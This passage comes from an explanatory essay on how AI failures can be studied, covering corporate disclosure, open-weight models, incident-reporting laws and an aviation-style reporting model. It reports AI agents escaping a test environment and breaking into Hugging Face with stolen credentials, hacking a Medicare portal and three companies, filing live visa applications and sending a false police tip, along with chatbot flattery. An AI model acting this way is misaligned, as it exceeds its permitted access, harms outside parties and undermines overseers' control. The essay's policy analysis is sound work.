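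A company may withdraw a model before anyone thinks of the right test, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release. It can also change a model and keep the same name. Suppose a researcher finds that a model misreads 12 of 40 clock faces in March and four in June. The company may have updated the weights to fix the fault, to train the model on those clocks or for some unrelated reason. Or it may have left the weights alone and changed the model's instructions. The researcher can't go back and test the March version to find out.

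All 13 companies in the Transparency Index published a list of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not publish a policy on how they number and retire versions. Even a version number may not be enough to identify exactly which model a customer is using, because companies sometimes store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. This can slightly alter the model's answers, so the index also covers whether companies disclose it for the models they serve to customers.

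Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it, so a failure found in that model can no longer reach the top of Jeong's scale of evidence. Over time, the best-supported cases in a catalogue will tend to come from open-weight models, whether or not those models fail more often.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, and the strongest concern the weights. A company can't recall weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. But few of the methods require a company to publish its weights. It could run a lesion experiment for a researcher, or let the researcher run it on the company's computers, without handing over the weights.

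Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. This weakens the usual compromise in software security, which is to publish a flaw once a fix is ready. The risk is a good reason to delay reports about ways around a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to delay reports about failures such as flattery or miscounting, which are of little use to attackers.

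Logs raise a separate privacy issue, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Summaries avoid much of the risk, and Wan and colleagues praise Anthropic for publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations. Summaries are useful for counting failures, but a case report needs the full conversation, which an investigator could ask the user's permission to use. Privacy doesn't justify withholding a version number or a system prompt.

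Other reasons are commercial. Companies may regard the computing power behind a model as an advantage over competitors, and a list of training sources could help people suing them for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Companies that report risks may find it harder to defend themselves when a customer sues.

Wan and colleagues reply that these pressures can't explain why companies differ so much. IBM met all 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. But IBM may have had less to lose. It estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, a small sum for this industry, and it sells mainly to businesses that want to know what risks they are taking.

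The reply about security is more persuasive. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had both given security as a reason for withholding other information.

Companies understandably fear lawsuits, but staying silent mostly protects them, and the public may be better off if they disclose their failures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public.

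### What companies disclose voluntarily

Some companies voluntarily publish a great deal. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview included a psychiatric assessment, and OpenAI has published several accounts of its own mistakes. These documents contain evidence that outsiders could not have collected, but they cover some subjects far better than others. The table shows the percentage of indicators that four companies met in 2025.

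| Subject | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 100% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 31% |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 37% |
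| Intended behaviour | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 67% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about how their models should behave and what could go wrong, but almost nothing about the training data. Yet they traced Claude's Russian answers and ChatGPT's goblins to training.

Outsiders often can't check the published results either. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests.

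Companies also choose when to disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. The company then sent the notice by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. A company may need some of that time to find out what happened. But if a reporter had not heard about the Google incident, it might not have entered any catalogue.

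### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI published a report and invited the evaluation organisation METR to investigate. METR released its own detailed report in late August.

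About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It has not disclosed the specific violations.

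The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors can see.

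Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what the policies said. A company can reasonably dismiss staff who mishandle confidential material, and the three reported reasons may differ in kind. But an outside investigator depends on employees who know which logs exist and how to interpret them. If those employees believe a misjudged message to METR could get them fired, they will probably share less, even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases.

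### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers can avoid much of this by studying open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may overstate open models' abilities.

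A delay of a few months would hardly matter for many failures. Language models have invented facts and flattered their users for years, and a mechanism found in one model may well still be present in models released months later. A delay matters more for failures that appear only once a model is capable enough, such as breaking out of a testing environment.

The bigger problem is that another company built the open-weight model with different data and training, so it is not an earlier version of the closed one. A benchmark score can't show whether the two models work the same way inside. Even one company's models can differ greatly. In the sepsis experiment, working in teams did great harm with Claude Mythos Preview but almost none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a researcher who studied only Sonnet would have missed the failure.

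Researchers have found persona features in open-weight models as well as in GPT-4o. This is encouraging, but it is easier to look for a mechanism that someone has already reported in another model.

The safest approach is to form a hypothesis using an open-weight model and then test its predictions on the closed one. For example, a researcher might find that an open-weight model invents facts mostly about people whose names it half recognises. If a closed model works the same way, it should invent more about minor celebrities than about complete unknowns, which anyone can check with a few hundred questions. A negative result would be evidence against a shared mechanism, though a positive one would not prove that the mechanism is the same.

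This approach works less well for explaining a particular incident. If a researcher trained an open-weight model on users' thumbs-up ratings and it started to flatter people, that would show that such a reward can cause flattery. To learn whether it caused GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, the researcher would still need OpenAI's weights and training records.

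## Would reporting rules and independent investigation open failures to study?

A law could require companies to keep the weights and training records behind a failure and let outsiders examine them. The laws in force in December 2026 only require a few large developers to tell officials about disasters, and officials keep most of the reports confidential. Some proposals from 2026 would give researchers much more to study, mainly by preserving evidence and setting up investigations that companies cannot refuse.

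### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

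The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four parts require an actual death, injury or catastrophe, as when a developer loses control of a model and it injures someone. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

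Even when an incident qualifies, the report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. That would fill two or three of the 13 sections in Jeong's case report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but that the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information from the reports.

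*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy. It adds that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. They also report that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition.

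The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish these reports.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that general laws cover some cases. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

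The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would fill that gap. Developers would have to report behaviour such as a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission, even if it harmed nobody. The bill also covers near misses, but only those that the developer's safeguards did nothing to prevent.

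Researchers would not see these reports either. The bill exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, though the Secretary of Commerce would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs and could share the reports with other agencies. The Secretary could subpoena a company's records, but only to check whether it had obeyed the reporting rules, not to find out why the model misbehaved.

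| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | What researchers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Yearly reports from the state's oversight office |
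| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or violated rights | "Without undue delay" | Nothing that the Act guarantees |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act (not yet law) | Developers chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | Attempts to evade control, dangerous capabilities, stolen weights and some near misses | 7 days | Nothing |

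Moran's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Other bills would also require incident reports, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Ted Lieu sponsored in July after the Hugging Face incident (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026). But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

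Shorter reporting deadlines would help less than they seem to, because they usually run from when the company discovers the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut a few days from a delay of more than two months.

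### A demand from the White House and ten voluntary practices

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. As of late November, however, no federal law clearly required companies to report incidents like this one.

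The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if those actions affect nobody outside the company. It defines a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

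The definition excludes actions that an attacker provoked, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The distinction is useful for a catalogue because an agent that obeys a malicious instruction and an agent that breaks out unprompted may do the same thing for different reasons. But an investigator has to know at least part of the cause before deciding whether an event belongs in the category.

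The guidance recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. The last of its ten practices is to share information publicly. A company that followed all ten would therefore give researchers more than any of the laws in the table requires. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among areas that need further work.

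Most of the failures researchers have studied so far would not count as control incidents. Claude did not bypass any controls when it invented a paper, nor did GPT-4o when it flattered users, nor did the program that sent sepsis patients home.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, reached the open internet and broke into another company. It is hard to think of a clearer case for a reporting rule, but existing rules worked badly here.

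California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the EU at all. The break-in didn't injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

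Moran's bill would probably have covered the incident, since it lists unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, but breaking into a real company would be unlikely to qualify.

The public has details of the incident because OpenAI chose to publish a report and invite METR to investigate. GovAI describes such investigations as limited and voluntary, and says they identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The lessons were mostly about containment. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that cybersecurity experts found technical controls and outside monitoring lacking in companies' test environments that summer. The disclosure prompted other developers to check their records, and they soon found similar incidents that nobody had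 noticed or disclosed.

Nobody knows how common such escapes are. According to Johnson, many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands may have happened over the summer. This is a guess because nobody recorded these escapes, and a better reporting rule would not reveal them now.

An investigator could also study how much of the behaviour came from the model's training and how much from OpenAI's test setup, by putting earlier versions of the model through the same test in a sealed environment and then repeating it with different instructions. American law gives no outside investigator the power to require these tests. The EU comes closer, because the AI Office can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, and the AI Office's main task is to decide whether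 a company broke the law.

### What GovAI's recommendations would give researchers

Of the seven recommendations GovAI's brief makes to policymakers, the most useful for research is to specify which data developers must preserve. If that data included the weights as well as the logs and instructions, researchers could in principle reproduce a failure in a withdrawn model years later. Storing the weights would be cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Logs take more space and raise privacy problems, so a rule might require companies to keep them only after an incident or near miss. A preservation requirement would also help regulators, because a company could not escape a penalty by losing the data.

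GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A company can narrow or withdraw an invitation like the one OpenAI gave METR. Critics quoted by Johnson object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than on established firms that respond to cyberattacks. Those firms would know how to trace a break-in but would be less able to work out why a model attempted one, so a good investigation would need both kinds of expertise.

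*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. In November 2026, DiMolfetta reported on a bill to create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board's value to researchers depends mostly on whether it publishes its findings and the evidence behind them. If it only advises a regulator, it will improve enforcement but won't add to the catalogue of known failures.

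Near misses matter more to researchers than to enforcers, who have little to punish when nobody was harmed. Suppose a developer's agents escape from their tests 400 times a year and one escape in 200 causes reportable harm. A rule that covered only harmful escapes would produce about two reports a year. If a new safeguard halved the number of escapes, reports would fall from two to one, which could easily be luck. If the rule also covered near misses, the same safeguard would cut reports from 400 to 200, a drop very unlikely to happen by chance.

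The brief would also extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's law covers some internal use, but its threshold excludes nearly all failures there. Failures in all three settings are often the best to study because the developer still has the training data, as Anthropic did when it investigated Claude's Russian replies.

Another recommendation is to make it easier to identify who is running an agent. Regulators need to know whom to hold responsible, and researchers could otherwise mistake two reports about the same agent for evidence that two agents share a fault.

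GovAI would require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. The checking is mostly for enforcement, but it could also produce a record of which repairs worked for which diagnoses, which the field lacks. The lessons would not necessarily be shared with academics. Several leading developers have already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the agreement worked were unclear.

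The remaining recommendation is to try out a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a company's report against it. Hoefer explains that a candid report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

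Moran's bill would give developers' reports generous legal protection. Nobody could use a report against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and governments could use it to regulate the developer only to enforce the reporting rules or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. A court could still hold the developer liable on other evidence, but a victim such as Hugging Face might struggle to get it, because most of it would be on the developer's computers.

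A safe harbour deliberately makes enforcement harder in exchange for better information. Moran's bill would give that information only to the government. But a report can be kept out of court and still be made public, as happens in aviation.

### What carries over from aviation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and publishes its reports, but the law bars their use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board establishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone or write regulations, but the aviation regulator has to respond to its recommendations. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, since they know their aircraft best, but the board controls the investigation.

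Near misses go to a separate system, which was set up in response to a crash. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

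Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and puts a selection of the reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries and examines, among other features, whether reports go to a regulator or to another government agency.

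The AI industry could copy much of this, including a body that receives reports and doesn't punish, protection for people who report promptly, public findings, and an investigator independent of both the company and the regulator. Protecting individuals may be especially valuable. A pilot can report without the airline's permission, but an engineer who sees a near miss at an AI company usually has to persuade the company to disclose it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, other engineers may be reluctant to try.

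Removing names from reports would be harder than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could probably identify the company from a short description of the incident. Pilots also tend to notice a near miss, whereas there may be no person watching an AI agent. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A confidential reporting channel would therefore miss any failure that those systems don't detect.

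Crash investigators also understand engines and metal fatigue well. Nobody understands a language model that well, so an AI board would often have to stop at a contributing cause, such as a badly isolated test. However, the board could rerun the failure, which is impossible with a wrecked aircraft.

Even a good voluntary reporting system would not show how common AI failures are. NASA's database has the same limitation for aviation, because pilots choose whether to report.

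### Floods of reports, leaks and smaller models

If the reporting threshold is too low, officials may receive more reports than they can use. CISA has had this problem with cyberattacks. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute told a hearing that the agency was "deluged with information that's not helpful", according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. The problem could be worse with AI, judging by the millions of transcripts Anthropic had to review to find four serious incidents.

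Severity scores would help because officials could get urgent reports within hours and minor ones in a monthly table. The federal guidance tells developers to set up such scores, but it lists a common scale as future work. The objection is also weaker for research than for emergencies. If companies recorded 10,000 minor escapes in the same form, a researcher could learn a lot from them, even though they would be of no use to an official looking for today's threat.

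Leaks are a more serious worry. A central collection of reports would describe weaknesses that companies may not have fixed. Heath Renfrow, co-founder of a cybersecurity firm, predicted in Security Magazine that CISA's reporting portal would become "a big target" for hackers. He also expected companies to avoid it because of legal liability and damage to their reputations. One answer is to release details according to their risk. The public could read what the agent did and why investigators think it did so, while the method of the break-in stayed with the affected companies until they had fixed the weakness. Approved researchers could examine full records on a secure computer, as they already do with medical data. This would reduce the risk of leaks but not eliminate it, because the full records would still have to be stored somewhere.

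Some critics think the rules cover the wrong models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that thresholds based on computing power can't account for agents, whose risks depend more on how independently they act, which tools they have and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about such a failure, because the model runs on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that turn models into products.

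A register of frontier incidents would also omit many failures relevant to AI pathology. It would never include the shop chatbot's wrong returns policy, and it would include the hospital assistant's methotrexate error only if somebody died and the model's developer found out.

Defenders of the present rules can answer that a few rich companies have the staff to comply, run the most capable models and hold most of the evidence. Extending a legal duty to every business with a chatbot would be expensive and would make the excess of reports much worse. CSET suggests a compromise of mandatory reports for the most important cases, voluntary reports for the rest, and a simple form for members of the public. California already lets the public report critical safety incidents, but holds them to the same threshold as companies, so a customer with a less serious failure to report still has to rely on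 an incident database or a journalist.
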